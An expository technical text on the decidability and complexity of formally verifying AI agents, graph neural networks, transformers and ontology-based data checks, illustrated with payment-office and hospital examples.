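AWS's Greenlight service seems meant to answer this kind of question. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that it searches combinations of tool calls for a path that breaks a rule and shows any it finds. If it finds none, AWS considers this a mathematical proof that the agent stays within its limits, but only for the rules and the system as the customer modeled them.

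### Verifying programs that run forever

Researchers in robotics have studied for decades when such a proof can cover histories of any length. Much of their work concerns Golog, a language that Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A Golog program combines actions using sequences, tests, loops and free choices. Separate axioms describe how each action changes the world. Here is a program for Teller, in English:

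Repeat forever: choose an invoice. If it is approved, pay it. Otherwise, ask for approval.

The property to verify might be that, on every run and at every moment,

∀i (Paid(i) → Approved(i)).

The program leaves some choices open and the initial situation may be only partly known, so a proof covers every run the program allows from every situation that fits the initial axioms. This verification problem is undecidable in general, because the axioms can use full first-order logic and the program can use an unlimited number of objects as memory.

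Jens Claßen, Martin Liebenau, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Benjamin Zarrieß proved in 2014 that verification becomes decidable under three restrictions:

- The axioms and tests use two-variable logic with counting, which extends the two-variable fragment with expressions such as "at least three".
- Actions have only local effects, meaning that an action changes facts only about the objects it names.
- The program chooses objects only from a fixed finite list.

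They also proved that dropping any one of these makes the problem undecidable again.

The restrictions work by limiting what can change. If the list has k objects, local actions can change at most k² facts about a two-place relation. There may be infinitely many other individuals, but the facts about them never change. The algorithm therefore needs to track only which changes have occurred and which of the program's finitely many conditions are true. It uses a reasoner for two-variable logic with counting to rule out impossible combinations, which leaves a finite graph to search. The graph can be huge, because twenty objects give 400 facts and up to 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

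Local effects rule out some ordinary actions, such as suspending every agent in a department, because the action names only the department. Zarrieß and Claßen showed in 2016 that either of two weaker conditions is enough when the axioms stay within the two-variable fragment and the program uses a finite list of actions with fixed arguments. In an *acyclic* theory, changes to one relation may depend on another, but these dependencies never form a cycle. For example, who gets suspended may depend on who is in the department, as long as department membership does not depend on who is suspended. A *flat* theory may contain cycles, but the conditions that determine an action's effects contain no quantifiers.

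The action "flag everyone who has a flagged supervisor" breaks both conditions. The rule for who gets a flag depends on who already has one, and it contains "there is a supervisor". Each repetition extends the flags one level further down the hierarchy, so the program can produce an unlimited number of different sets of flagged people.

Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi showed that checking rules about sequences of actions is also decidable if the number of facts in each relation never exceeds a fixed limit, even though the objects may change over time. A payments office with at most 100 open invoices meets this condition as long as it drops closed invoices from its records, even if it handles millions over the years. The algorithm can treat situations that differ only in the names of the invoices as the same, which leaves finitely many to check. But a rule that no order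 ever gets a second refund requires a growing list of refunded orders, which exceeds the limit.

Golog's tests concern facts about the world, but a robot or software agent often has only uncertain information about them. Vaishak Belle and Levesque's *belief programs* extend Golog with tests on probabilities, such as "if the invoice is genuine with probability above 0.95, pay it". Suppose Teller starts with a probability of 0.5 that the invoice is genuine and uses a check that is right 80% of the time. The probability rises to 0.8 after one positive result, about 0.94 after two and about 0.98 after three. Although the invoice is either genuine or fake, there are infinitely many possible degrees of belief about it.

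Verification of belief programs is undecidable even when the world has finitely many states. If an agent cannot observe anything and its actions have random effects, the probability it should assign to being in a given state is the probability that a *probabilistic automaton* accepts the same sequence of actions. Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that no algorithm can determine, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some sequence with probability above one half. So no algorithm can verify, for every belief program, that the agent's belief never goes above one half.

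### Ontologies that change over time

A *knowledge and action base* combines an ontology with actions that change the recorded facts. Babak Bagheri Hariri, Diego Calvanese and colleagues studied such systems in 2013, using a version of DL-Lite, the family of logics behind the QL profile. An action first queries the knowledge base, so its condition can depend on inferred facts as well as recorded ones. It then produces a new set of facts, which may include new objects. If the new facts contradict the ontology, the system does not allow the action.

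Verification is undecidable in general when actions can create new objects. For example, if adding a payment agent also creates a deputy who is a payment agent, that deputy needs a deputy too, and the number of agents may grow forever. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that verification is decidable if the actions are *weakly acyclic*, which roughly means that new objects cannot lead to further new objects in a cycle. This condition rules out the deputy example but allows an action that creates a payment record for each existing invoice. Designers can check the condition from the text of the actions.

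Another approach adds time to the description logic itself. *Temporal description logics* have operators such as ○, where ○C contains everything that will be in C at the next moment. The axiom PaymentAgent ⊑ ○PaymentAgent means that payment agents remain payment agents. The computational complexity of reasoning depends heavily on whether the logic lets a writer declare that a relation, such as "was created by", never changes.

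| Where temporal operators may appear | No fixed relations | With fixed relations |
|---|---|---|
| Only in front of whole ALC axioms | ExpTime-complete | 2ExpTime-complete |
| Inside ALC concepts, with axioms that hold at all times | ExpTime-complete | Undecidable |

The undecidable case has a short proof that uses the tiling problem again. Let there be a class for each type of tile, with every individual in exactly one of these classes at each moment, and let "right" be a fixed relation. For each tile type T, add the axioms

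- ⊤ ⊑ ∃right.⊤
- T ⊑ ∀right.(the tiles allowed to the right of T)
- T ⊑ ○(the tiles allowed above T)

Any individual starts a chain of individuals linked by "right". Each individual in the chain is a column of the grid, and each moment is a row. Because "right" never changes, neighboring columns stay neighbors in every row, so the axioms are satisfiable exactly when the tiles can cover the grid. The fixed relation alone makes the squares close, whereas the earlier proof for ALC needed transitive relations and number limits.

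If the relation "right" could change over time, an individual might have a different neighbor at each moment, and the rows would not line up. If temporal operators could appear only in front of whole axioms, a writer could state that an axiom will hold tomorrow but could not connect an individual's tile today with its tile tomorrow. A company that wants to verify rules about permanent relations therefore has to be careful about putting temporal operators inside concepts.

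### Model checking a language model's choices

All these methods need a formal description of the agent's program, but a language model is not written in Golog. If the task has finitely many states, *model checking* is an alternative that treats the language model as a black box. It explores every reachable state of a system to test whether a temporal property holds.

The model's choices have to be *memoryless*, so that they depend only on the current state. Dennis Gross, Helge Spieker and Arnaud Gotlieb built a tool for this in 2025. It works as follows:

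1. The tool describes the current state in a prompt.
2. The language model replies, and the tool reads an action from the reply.
3. The tool adds every state that could follow from that action, with its probability.
4. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left.
5. A model checker called Storm calculates the probability of the event that the user wants to rule out or limit.

For example, suppose Teller sends a payment. With probability 0.9 the payment goes through and the bank confirms it. With probability 0.05 it goes through but the confirmation gets lost, and with probability 0.05 it fails without any message. The model's policy is to send the payment again whenever there is no confirmation. Let P be the probability that the bank pays the invoice more than once. If the confirmation gets lost, a second payment is certain, because Teller will keep trying until one is confirmed.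 If the payment fails, Teller is back at the start. So

P = 0.05 + 0.05P,

which gives P ≈ 0.053. A requirement that duplicates happen at most 1% of the time would fail. If the model instead looked up the payment in the bank's records before trying again, and the records were accurate, P would be 0.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested open-weight models on standard grid-world tasks, in which an agent moves around a board and tries to reach some squares or avoid others. Verification worked when they fixed the random seed, so that the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The models generally did worse than programs trained on the tasks with deep reinforcement learning. Newer models would probably do better, but the method would have the same limits.

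The number of states limits what the tool can check, because it has to run the model once for each state it reaches. Ten invoices with four statuses each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. At one second per reply, the tool would need about 12 days. An agent that remembers its conversation is much harder to check, because its state includes all the text it has seen. The result also applies only to one version of the model and one way of writing the prompts, and it assumes the probabilities for the bank are right.

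*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes checking an agent while it runs. The system translates the agent's inputs and outputs into formal events and estimates the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that failure is impossible. This requires no complete model in advance, but the probability of rare failures is hard to estimate from observation. If a particular failure has not occurred in 300 independent runs, its probability could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). An office that makes 10,000 payments a day could then average 100 such failures a day.

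## Verifying neural networks through logic

Model checking cannot cover a network with unlimited possible inputs, such as a fraud detector that has to work on any pattern of transfers. Another method relies on the fact that a trained network is a fixed calculation made of sums, multiplications by constants and a few simple functions. If an algorithm can translate every network of some class into a formula of a decidable logic, a program can check whether a network in that class ever accepts an input with a certain property. The program translates the network, adds the property to the formula, and tests the result for satisfiability, which covers every input, however large.

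### Networks that compute on graphs

A graph neural network takes a graph as input and computes a list of numbers for each vertex (point) of the graph. Companies use such networks to recommend products and search for new drugs. In the payments office, each vertex could be an account, with an edge from v to u if v has sent money to u. The input also records whether each account is flagged for fraud and whether it is verified, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

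Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, define one layer of the network as follows. If x(v) is the list of numbers at v before the layer, the list after it is

x′(v) = f(C·x(v) + A·out(v) + B·in(v) + R·all + b).

- out(v) is the sum of x(u) over every u that v has an edge to.
- in(v) is the sum of x(u) over every u that has an edge to v.
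- all is the sum of x(u) over every vertex in the graph. Engineers call this term the global readout.
- C, A, B and R are tables of fractions, and b is a list of fractions. Training sets their values.
- f is the activation function, which the network applies to each number separately.

A common activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged. Truncated ReLU also turns every number above 1 into 1. After the last layer, the network accepts v if the first number in v's list is at least 1/2. A network is local if R is zero in every layer, so each layer combines information only from a vertex and its neighbors.

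### From a network to a formula

The logic needs a way to compare numbers of neighbors. A *Presburger quantifier* has the form

λ₁·#y[φ₁(x, y)] + … + λₖ·#y[φₖ(x, y)] ≥ δ,

where #y[φ(x, y)] is the number of individuals y for which φ(x, y) is true, and the λs and δ are integers. Other comparisons, such as =, are allowed too. The name comes from Mojżesz Presburger, who proved in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers is decidable if it has addition but no multiplication of one unknown by another. These quantifiers can express conditions that first-order logic cannot, such as "x has sent money to more flagged accounts than verified ones".

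Here is a one-layer network for finding suspicious accounts. Let p be the number of flagged accounts that x has sent money to, and q the number of verified accounts that have sent money to x. The network computes

score(x) = f(p/2 − q/4),

where f is truncated ReLU. The score is at least 1/2 exactly when p/2 − q/4 is, so after multiplying by 4 we get a formula for the accounts that the network reports:

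2·#y[Sends(x, y) ∧ Flagged(y)] − #y[Sends(y, x) ∧ Verified(y)] ≥ 2.

The office can now ask questions about all possible graphs, such as whether every reported account has a transfer to at least one flagged account. The answer is yes, because if p were 0, the condition would be −q ≥ 2, which is impossible. The office can also ask whether the network reports every account that has sent money to three flagged accounts. It does not, because with p = 3 the condition fails once q reaches 5, so a fraudster could escape detection by getting five verified accounts to send a small payment.

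A second layer would use the scores of neighboring accounts. This is still manageable because the scores are always multiples of 1/4 between 0 and 1, so there are only five of them. Each has its own formula. For example, the score is 3/4 exactly when 2p − q = 3, and 1 exactly when 2p − q ≥ 4. The sum of the neighbors' scores is then

¼·(number with score ¼) + ½·(number with score ½) + ¾·(number with score ¾) + (number with score 1),

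which is again a weighted sum of counts. Repeating this for each layer translates the whole network.

Benedikt and colleagues prove that this works for any activation function that is constant below some number and constant above another, which they call eventually constant. If the weights are fractions, everything the network adds up has a common denominator, so only finitely many values fall between the two thresholds. With a weight of √2, there could be infinitely many. Even with fractions, the formula can be huge, because a single weight of 1/1,000,000 allows 1,000,001 values.

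The translation also works in the other direction. If p and q are now 1 for true and 0 for false, and w is a weighted count, truncated ReLU can compute each part of a formula:

- "not p" is f(1 − p).
- "p and q" is f(p + q − 1).
- "w ≥ δ" is f(w − δ + 1).

Networks with eventually constant activation functions therefore accept exactly the vertices that formulas of this logic can describe. If the network is local, every count in its formula covers only neighbors, so the formula belongs to a guarded two-variable logic with Presburger quantifiers. Bartosz Bednarczyk and colleagues proved in 2021 that an algorithm can decide whether a formula of that logic is true in some finite graph.

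### Which graph networks can be verified

The next table gives the results of Benedikt and colleagues on deciding whether a network accepts some vertex of some graph. "One direction" means that each layer adds up numbers only along outgoing edges. The results for both directions also hold for undirected graphs.

| Activation function | Local, one direction | Local, both directions | Global readout, one direction | Global readout, both directions |
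|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Open | Undecidable |
| Any eventually constant function | Decidable | Decidable | Open | Undecidable |
| ReLU, or piecewise linear functions in general | NExpTime-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The PSPACE result comes from checking a tree one branch at a time, as with a single ALC concept. A local network with L layers uses only information from within L steps of a vertex, so a tree of depth L is enough. Some vertices may need exponentially many children, but these fall into a small number of kinds, so the program only has to store the number of each. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because these networks can express every ALC concept that uses only one relation. For example, ∃r.C becomes "the number of r-successors in C is at least 1". If the number of layers is fixed, the problem is NP-complete.

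Global readout causes trouble because it lets a network multiply. Suppose classes P, Q and S have p, q and s members. A formula can require that

- every member of P has as many edges into S as there are members of Q, and
- every member of S has exactly one edge from P.

Counting the edges from P to S in two ways gives s = p·q. The first requirement needs a global count of Q, and the second needs incoming edges. Truncated ReLU does not get in the way, because the network subtracts one count from the other before applying it. A network can therefore test whether the sizes of classes solve a system of polynomial equations. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970, completing work by several others, that no algorithm can decide whether such a system has a solution in whole numbers. (This was the tenth of the problems that Hilbert posed in 1900.)

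Ordinary ReLU makes multiplication possible without a global readout. Suppose account r has sent money to k accounts, m of which are flagged, and none of the k accounts has received money from anyone else. The network computes as follows:

1. The first layer adds up the flags of the accounts that r has sent money to, which puts the number m at r.
2. The second layer adds up numbers along incoming edges, which puts m at each of the k accounts.
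3. The third layer adds these up again at r, which gives k·m.

Further steps can compare k·m with a fixed number. A larger network can also test whether each of the k accounts has only one incoming edge and handle a whole system of equations. With truncated ReLU, the first step would give 1 for any m above 0, and the product would be lost. With ReLU in one direction only, r cannot pass m to its neighbors, so nothing forces them all to hold the same number. There may then be infinitely many possible values, but formulas with addition alone can describe them, so the problem is decidable.

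A designer who wants to verify a local network could use truncated ReLU for this reason, though this limits what the network can compute. Benedikt and colleagues prove that no local network with an eventually constant activation function, such as truncated ReLU, can always tell whether a vertex has equally many two-step paths to green and to blue vertices, whereas a local ReLU network can. In the payments office, this might mean comparing how often money reaches flagged and verified accounts through an intermediary.

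The cases marked "open" in the table now have at least a partial answer. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* that the problem is NExpTime-complete with truncated ReLU and integer weights. Combined with the earlier translations, this result seems to show that the problem is also decidable with fractional weights. One translation turns a network with fractional weights into a formula, and the other turns that formula into a truncated-ReLU network with integer weights. The second network may be far larger than the first, so this argument does not give the same time bound.

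### Networks with rounded numbers

Real networks calculate with rounded numbers. Engineers often *quantize* a network, which means storing its numbers in only a few bits, such as eight. This rounding can change what the network does. Suppose a network gives each flagged neighbor a weight of 1/3 and reports an account when the total reaches 1. With eight bits after the binary point, the nearest number to 1/3 is 85/256, and three of those add up to 255/256. The exact network reports an account with three flagged neighbors and the quantized one does not, so a proof about the exact network would not apply to the program the office runs.

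Quantization also makes more questions decidable. Chernobrovkin and colleagues consider networks with global readout that add up numbers along outgoing edges, using arithmetic that stops at the largest number it can store. With ReLU and exact numbers, verification of these networks is undecidable. With n-bit numbers it is decidable, for ReLU and for any other activation function that a program can compute in time exponential in n. They study three tasks:

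| Task | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the network accepts everything with the property | Every power plant that serves over a thousand users is classified as essential | coNExpTime-complete |
| Necessity: everything the network accepts has the property | Every power plant classified as essential has at least three substations | coNExpTime-complete |
| Consistency: the network accepts something with the property | A wind farm with a capacity under 12 megawatts can be classified as essential | NExpTime-complete |

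(For a problem in coNExpTime, it is the no answers that have certificates a program can check in exponential time.)

The proof sorts the vertices into types according to their values in the calculation. If the calculation has s parts, each with 2ⁿ possible values, there are at most 2^(ns) types. The program can then work with types instead of individual vertices. It has to determine which types occur, how many vertices of each type there are, and which types have edges to which. This gives an exponentially long list of conditions on the sizes of sets, and finding a solution to such a list is in NP, so the whole procedure is in NExpTime.

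Without global readout, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete. Readout does not make running a network much harder, since we can add edges between all pairs of vertices and sum along them. But to verify the network, a program has to search all possible graphs and make sure these extra edges join every pair. With global readout, a formula can also limit the total number of vertices, and the hardness proof uses this limit to describe a grid with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns.

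The theorem assumes that the computer adds up the neighbors' numbers in a fixed order, but in floating-point arithmetic the order can change the sum. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice gives 16,777,216, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The proof also replaces repeated addition of a number with multiplication, which is not always correct in floating point. The theorem therefore fits some kinds of fixed-point arithmetic better than the floating-point formats that many networks use.

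Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested whether quantization harms accuracy, using 9,000 models on random graphs and 80 on a network of interacting proteins. Storing the weights in eight bits usually changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. On the protein data, performance held up down to six bits and dropped markedly below that. This suggests that numbers with few bits are precise enough for these tasks. But the tested models are not exactly the ones in the theorem, because the software quantized only the weights in advance and kept the results between operations in floating point.

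They also built a prototype verifier, which translates a trained network into a C program and uses an SMT-based tool to look for counterexamples with a limited number of vertices. With this limit, the three tasks become NP-complete or coNP-complete, but going from one vertex to two still increased the running time dramatically. The verifier can also miss counterexamples larger than the limit. In the fraud example, the smallest counterexample has nine accounts: the one that escapes detection, three flagged recipients and five verified senders (assuming no account is both flagged and verified, and none pays itself). A search limited to eight accounts would miss it.

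### Transformers

Most language models are transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformer encoders, which read a whole text and compute one output, for example to classify a message as spam. The encoder first turns each symbol and its position into a list of numbers. In each layer, an *attention head* then computes a score for every pair of positions and gives each position a weighted average of the numbers at all positions, with more weight on those that score higher. The usual version, softmax, gives every position some weight, while a simpler version, hardmax, weights the highest-scoring positions equally and ignores the rest.

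Many practical questions about an encoder reduce to whether there is any text that it accepts. Suppose an office uses an encoder to screen payment requests and wants to know whether it ever accepts one in which the word "amount" is not followed by a number. A program could combine the encoder with a test for that mistake and check whether the combination accepts anything.

Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the question for all encoders of a kind that theorists often study. These encoders use hardmax, compute scores with a small ReLU network, and calculate with exact numbers. The proof uses a tiling problem on a triangular region, written out as a single text. The rows have 1, 2, 3 and more tiles, so the number of tiles before each row is a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3. The numbers for each position include such a sum, which lets an attention head find the tile in the neighboring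 row so that the encoder can check whether the two match. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Two restrictions make it decidable:

| Restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Texts have at most n symbols, with n written as n strokes | NP-complete |
| Texts have at most n symbols, with n written in binary | NExpTime-complete |
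| Fixed number of bits, and position numbers that repeat regularly | In NExpTime |
| Fixed number of bits, and any position numbers | Decidable and NExpTime-hard |

The first two rows describe the same search. They differ because complexity theory measures time against the length of the input, and a limit of a million symbols takes only 20 digits to write in binary.

Fixing the number of bits in an encoder has much the same effect as limiting the length of the text. Each position can have only finitely many lists of numbers, and attention loses precision over long texts. Suppose weights have eight bits after the binary point and 600 positions have equal scores. Each should get a weight of 1/600, but the smallest positive weight is 1/256, so all 600 weights round to zero. Because of these limits, a program needs to search only texts up to some length, although that length may be exponential.

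These results are relevant to real transformers, even though each has a maximum input length and a fixed number of bits. A program could decide the question for such a model by trying every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols already gives 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 symbols. The undecidability result means that no method can handle all encoders and texts of every length, and NExpTime-hardness means that finite precision does not make a fast general method possible. Neither result rules out a fast method for the particular networks that training produces.

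The results also do not rule out incomplete methods, and all the existing verification methods that Sälzer and colleagues found for transformers are incomplete. Sälzer and colleagues leave out transformers that also have a decoder, which generates text, because earlier work had shown that these can carry out any computation if they calculate with exact numbers. Almost every question about them is then undecidable.

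### Networks with a fixed number of inputs

A feed-forward network, such as a simple image classifier, has a fixed number of inputs. For these networks, ReLU causes no undecidability. If y = ReLU(z), then either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. A network with k ReLU units therefore splits into at most 2ᵏ cases, each a set of linear inequalities that a program can solve in polynomial time. A typical question is whether changing every pixel of an image by at most 2% could change its classification.

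The problem is in NP because the list of units with a positive input is a certificate that a bad input exists. Guy Katz and colleagues reported in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with just one layer of ReLU units.

ReLU causes no difficulty here because the network only multiplies unknown numbers by constants. In the graph example, the number of neighbors k and the value m were both unknown, and adding m once for each neighbor multiplied them. If no node may have more than, say, 1,000 neighbors, a program can consider each possible k separately, so k is a constant in each case. Sälzer and Lange proved in 2023 that some verification problems for graph networks are decidable under such a limit.

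The sigmoid function, an older activation function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, has the formula

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Verifying sigmoid networks requires more than linear arithmetic, because the conditions contain exponentials. Alfred Tarski proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, and asked whether it stays decidable when the exponential function is added. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials, is true. If the theory with the exponential function is decidable, so is the verification of sigmoid networks, because we can write every such network as a formula with exponentials.

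In 2023, Omri Isac, Yoni Zohar, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz proved that verifying neural networks with a particular set of piecewise smooth activation functions is decidable if and only if Tarski's theory of the real numbers with exponentials is decidable. Tarski had asked whether that theory is decidable, and the question was still open when they wrote, so nobody knew whether any algorithm could verify all such networks.

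In practice, a small tolerance avoids the difficulty. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that if every variable has a limited range, an algorithm can always answer either that no solution exists or that one exists once the conditions are loosened by a chosen small amount. The second answer can be a false alarm, but this is usually acceptable for a safety check because the first answer is reliable.

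Rounding affects feed-forward networks and graph networks differently. A quantized network with a fixed number of inputs has finitely many possible inputs, so verification is decidable for every computable activation function, including the sigmoid. However, rounding may make verification harder for ReLU networks. Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying the exact behavior of quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is also about individual bits, whereas the problem is in NP for networks that calculate with real numbers.

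### Choosing a property to prove

Whether a program can verify a neural network depends on the network's arithmetic and architecture, not on how important the property is. Changing ReLU to truncated ReLU in a local graph network can make an undecidable problem decidable, but the office still has to find a property that would be useful to prove.

Checking only one property can be misleading. The fraud network passed the test that every account it reports has sent money to a flagged account, but a network that never reports any account would pass too. The office also needs to check a sufficiency property, for example that the network reports every account that has sent money to three flagged accounts, and the fraud network fails this test.

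Chernobrovkin and colleagues suggest a similar pair of tests for a network that recognizes dogs in a graph of people, animals and their body parts. Everything it recognizes as a dog should be an animal, and it should be able to recognize a dog with three legs. These tests could reveal serious mistakes, but a network could pass both and still classify every cat as a dog. Ruling out all mistakes would require a formula that defines a dog in terms of the graph, and anyone who had that formula could use it instead of the network.

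Proofs about all graphs can also fail because of graphs that never occur in practice. If no account in the office's records could ever receive money from five verified accounts, the counterexample to the sufficiency property would not matter. The office can add such limits to the formula, and Chernobrovkin and colleagues show how to add a maximum number of neighbors. But each limit is an assumption about future data, and a fraudster may be able to break it. For example, a fraudster could probably arrange small payments from five verified accounts without much difficulty.

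In this logic, the numbers in the property must also have the same width as the network's. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so a formula using such integers could not express "over a thousand users".

For transformers, the properties that are easy to state are mostly about the form of the text. For example, the office could try to prove that its encoder never accepts a request in which "amount" is not followed by a number. But an ordinary program can check each request for this mistake in a fraction of a second. Unlike the proof, this check would remain valid after the office retrained the encoder.

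## Missing facts and exceptions to rules

A program that reasons from records has to treat facts that nobody recorded in some way. Suppose a hospital has the rule "every released drug order has an approving physician", which in a description logic is

ReleasedOrder ⊑ ∃approvedBy.Physician.

The records list order 12 as released but name no approver. An OWL reasoner derives that some physician approved it and reports no problem, because the records are consistent with a physician having approved the order without anyone writing it down. A database query for released orders with no physician recorded as approver returns order 12.

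The reasoner makes the *open-world assumption*, under which a fact not stated may still be true. The query makes the *closed-world assumption*, under which a fact is false if it is neither stated nor derivable. The reasoner therefore checks whether the order could have an approver, while the query checks whether the hospital has a record of the approver. Both languages can be decidable, and both programs answer their own question correctly, so the hospital has to notice for itself that the questions are different.

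Treating missing facts as false is not always the cautious choice. It stops order 12 because the rule requires a record. But if a program checks whether a patient is allergic to penicillin and nobody has asked the patient, the same assumption allows the prescription.

### Checking data with SHACL

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a W3C standard since 2017, is for checking whether data are complete and well formed. The data must be in RDF, a format in which each fact links two items by a relation. A *shape* states which items to check and what must be true of them:

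```
:ReleasedOrderShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :ReleasedOrder ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path :approvedBy ;
    sh:qualifiedMinCount 1 ;
    sh:qualifiedValueShape [ sh:class :Physician ]
  ] .
```

A validator lists order 12 as a violation. Pareti and Konstantinidis (2021), in *A Review of SHACL*, give a similar example of an employee with no office number. They note that if no shape refers to itself, directly or through other shapes, a single database query can always do the whole check.

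A validator examines only the items a shape targets. Suppose a shape targets released orders, and the records state that the pharmacy dispensed order 14 but don't list it as released. Even if an ontology entails that every dispensed order is released, a validator that doesn't use the ontology will skip order 14. W3C's latest draft of the standard, *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), lets the author of the shapes require a kind of inference before validation. A validator that doesn't support that inference must report a failure, which is safer than ELK's practice of skipping an unsupported axiom with a warning.

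Inference can also hide violations. If the program first runs the chase, which creates a new individual for each unknown approver, order 12 will have an approver and pass the check. The hospital should therefore use its ontology to find released orders but not to create approvers.

### Shapes that refer to each other

Shapes may refer to each other in a circle, but the standard does not define how to interpret such references. Pareti and Konstantinidis give the example of a restaurant whose daily special must be vegetarian. A dish is vegetarian if it has ingredients and all of them are vegetarian, and an ingredient is vegetarian if some vegetarian dish contains it. The only recorded fact is that the daily special contains chicken. Two assignments fit these definitions, one in which the dish and the chicken are both vegetarian and one in which neither is.

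The data pass *brave* validation, which requires at least one assignment to make the special vegetarian, but fail *cautious* validation, which requires every assignment to do so. Other proposals reject the vegetarian chicken because the two claims support only each other.

The choice also affects how much computation validation takes. Suppose a hospital has three rooms, and each patient has a list of others who must not share their room. A writer can define the shape Room1 as "whatever is in Room1", and likewise for the other two, so that a validator may put any patient in any room. Another shape requires every patient to be in exactly one room, apart from everyone on their list. Under brave validation, the data pass if some allocation meets these requirements. Deciding whether one exists is equivalent to deciding whether a graph can be colored with three colors so that no neighbors match,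 which is NP-complete.

Under the *well-founded* semantics, the validator starts with nothing decided and repeatedly adds what it can derive, without guessing. It also marks as false any group of claims that could only support each other, such as those about the chicken. A shape defined as its own negation stays undecided. Each round settles at least one pair of an item and a shape, and the number of pairs is the number of items times the number of shapes, so the process takes polynomial time.

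### Asking about all possible data

Validation checks a single data set, but a designer may also want to know whether any data set could pass. If one department requires two approvers for every released order and another allows at most one, no data set with a released order can satisfy both rules. A data set without released orders would still pass, so the designer needs to check whether any passing data set contains a released order.

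Pareti, Konstantinidis and Mogavero (2021), in *Satisfiability and Containment of Recursive SHACL*, prove that this kind of question is undecidable for the full language. SHACL can describe the grid of the tiling problem by combining two paths with a count: "at most one point is reachable by going right and then up, or up and then right". Two large fragments are decidable:

- One allows every kind of path but excludes counting beyond "at least one", as well as comparisons that require two relations to have equal or ordered values. Its questions take at most doubly exponential time.
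- The other allows counting and tests for equal values but limits paths to a single relation, which may be optional. It is NExpTime-complete.

The shape for drug orders needs only "at least one" and belongs to a smaller base language. The next table gives the computational complexity for that language. "Brave" means that one assignment is enough, provided it fits the definitions and leaves nothing undecided.

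| Question | No circular shapes | Circular, brave | Circular, well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this data set pass? | P-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Could any data set pass? | ExpTime-complete | ExpTime-complete | Exponential time |
| Does every data set that passes A also pass B? | ExpTime-complete | Undecidable | Exponential time |

*Consistent Query Answering over SHACL Constraints* (2024) summarizes the results behind the first two entries in the top row. The last row matters when somebody rewrites the shapes and wants to be sure the new version is at least as strict as the old one. In *Static Analysis of Recursive SHACL* (2026), Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus proved both of that row's results about circular shapes.

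In the undecidability proof, validating data against document B means searching for a labeling. Data pass B if a validator can label every point *a* or *b* so that, from some point, going right then up leads to an *a* and going up then right leads to a *b*. Data fail B only if no such labeling exists, which means that the two routes from any given point always end at the same place, as they do in a grid. Document A requires tiles that match, so some data set passes A and fails B exactly when the tiles can cover the grid. The well-founded semantics gives each data set only one assignment, so validation against B cannot search through labelings.

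### Closing part of an ontology

The hospital could instead keep its ontology and close only some of the terms, so that each closed class or relation contains exactly what the data list. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018) mention OpenStreetMap as an application in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, since its geographic data are complete but its annotations are not. If the hospital closes approvedBy, order 12 contradicts the rule and the reasoner reports the contradiction. But if a nurse is the only recorded approver of order 13 and the class Physician is still open, the reasoner may conclude that the nurse is a physician, so the hospital has to close Physician too.

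Closing terms can make queries much harder because it introduces "or". Suppose an axiom states that every patient is in some room, and the class of rooms is closed with three rooms listed in the data. Each patient must then be in room 1, 2 or 3. Deciding whether every allocation puts some pair of patients who should be kept apart in the same room is the coloring problem again, since the answer is yes exactly when no safe allocation exists. The axiom can be written in both EL and DL-Lite, where such queries take polynomial time in the size of the data if every term is open, but are coNP-hard with closed terms.

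Lutz and colleagues show that a program can tell in polynomial time whether a given ontology in either language, with a given choice of closed terms, leads to such hard queries. When it does not, closing the terms changes no answers unless the data contradict the ontology. Closing them may still be worthwhile, since a contradiction reveals order 12. A company that cares about only one query may also gain more from closing terms, because this can change the answer to that query without making it hard.

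### Asking what is known

Raymond Reiter argued in the 1980s that constraints on a database are really about what the database knows. Let K mean "the knowledge base entails that". Two statements about order 12 look similar:

- K ∃y approvedBy(order12, y) is true, because the rule entails that somebody approved the order.
- ∃y K approvedBy(order12, y) is false, because the knowledge base does not entail it of any particular person.

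The hospital wants every order known to be released to have a particular person who is known to be a physician and known to have approved it. A program can check this with two ordinary queries. The first lists every order that the knowledge base entails is released. The second lists every order for which the knowledge base entails that a particular named person is a physician and approved it. Any order on the first list but not the second fails the check. The check is decidable whenever both queries are, and it takes about as much computation as they do.

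Unlike a plain SHACL check, this one uses everything in the ontology. Suppose Mira approved order 15, and the records show only that Mira heads the cardiology department. If the ontology entails that whoever heads a clinical department is a physician, the order passes. But a careless axiom can also make an order pass. If the ontology includes "whoever approves a drug order is a physician", the nurse who approved order 13 counts as a known physician, and that order passes too.

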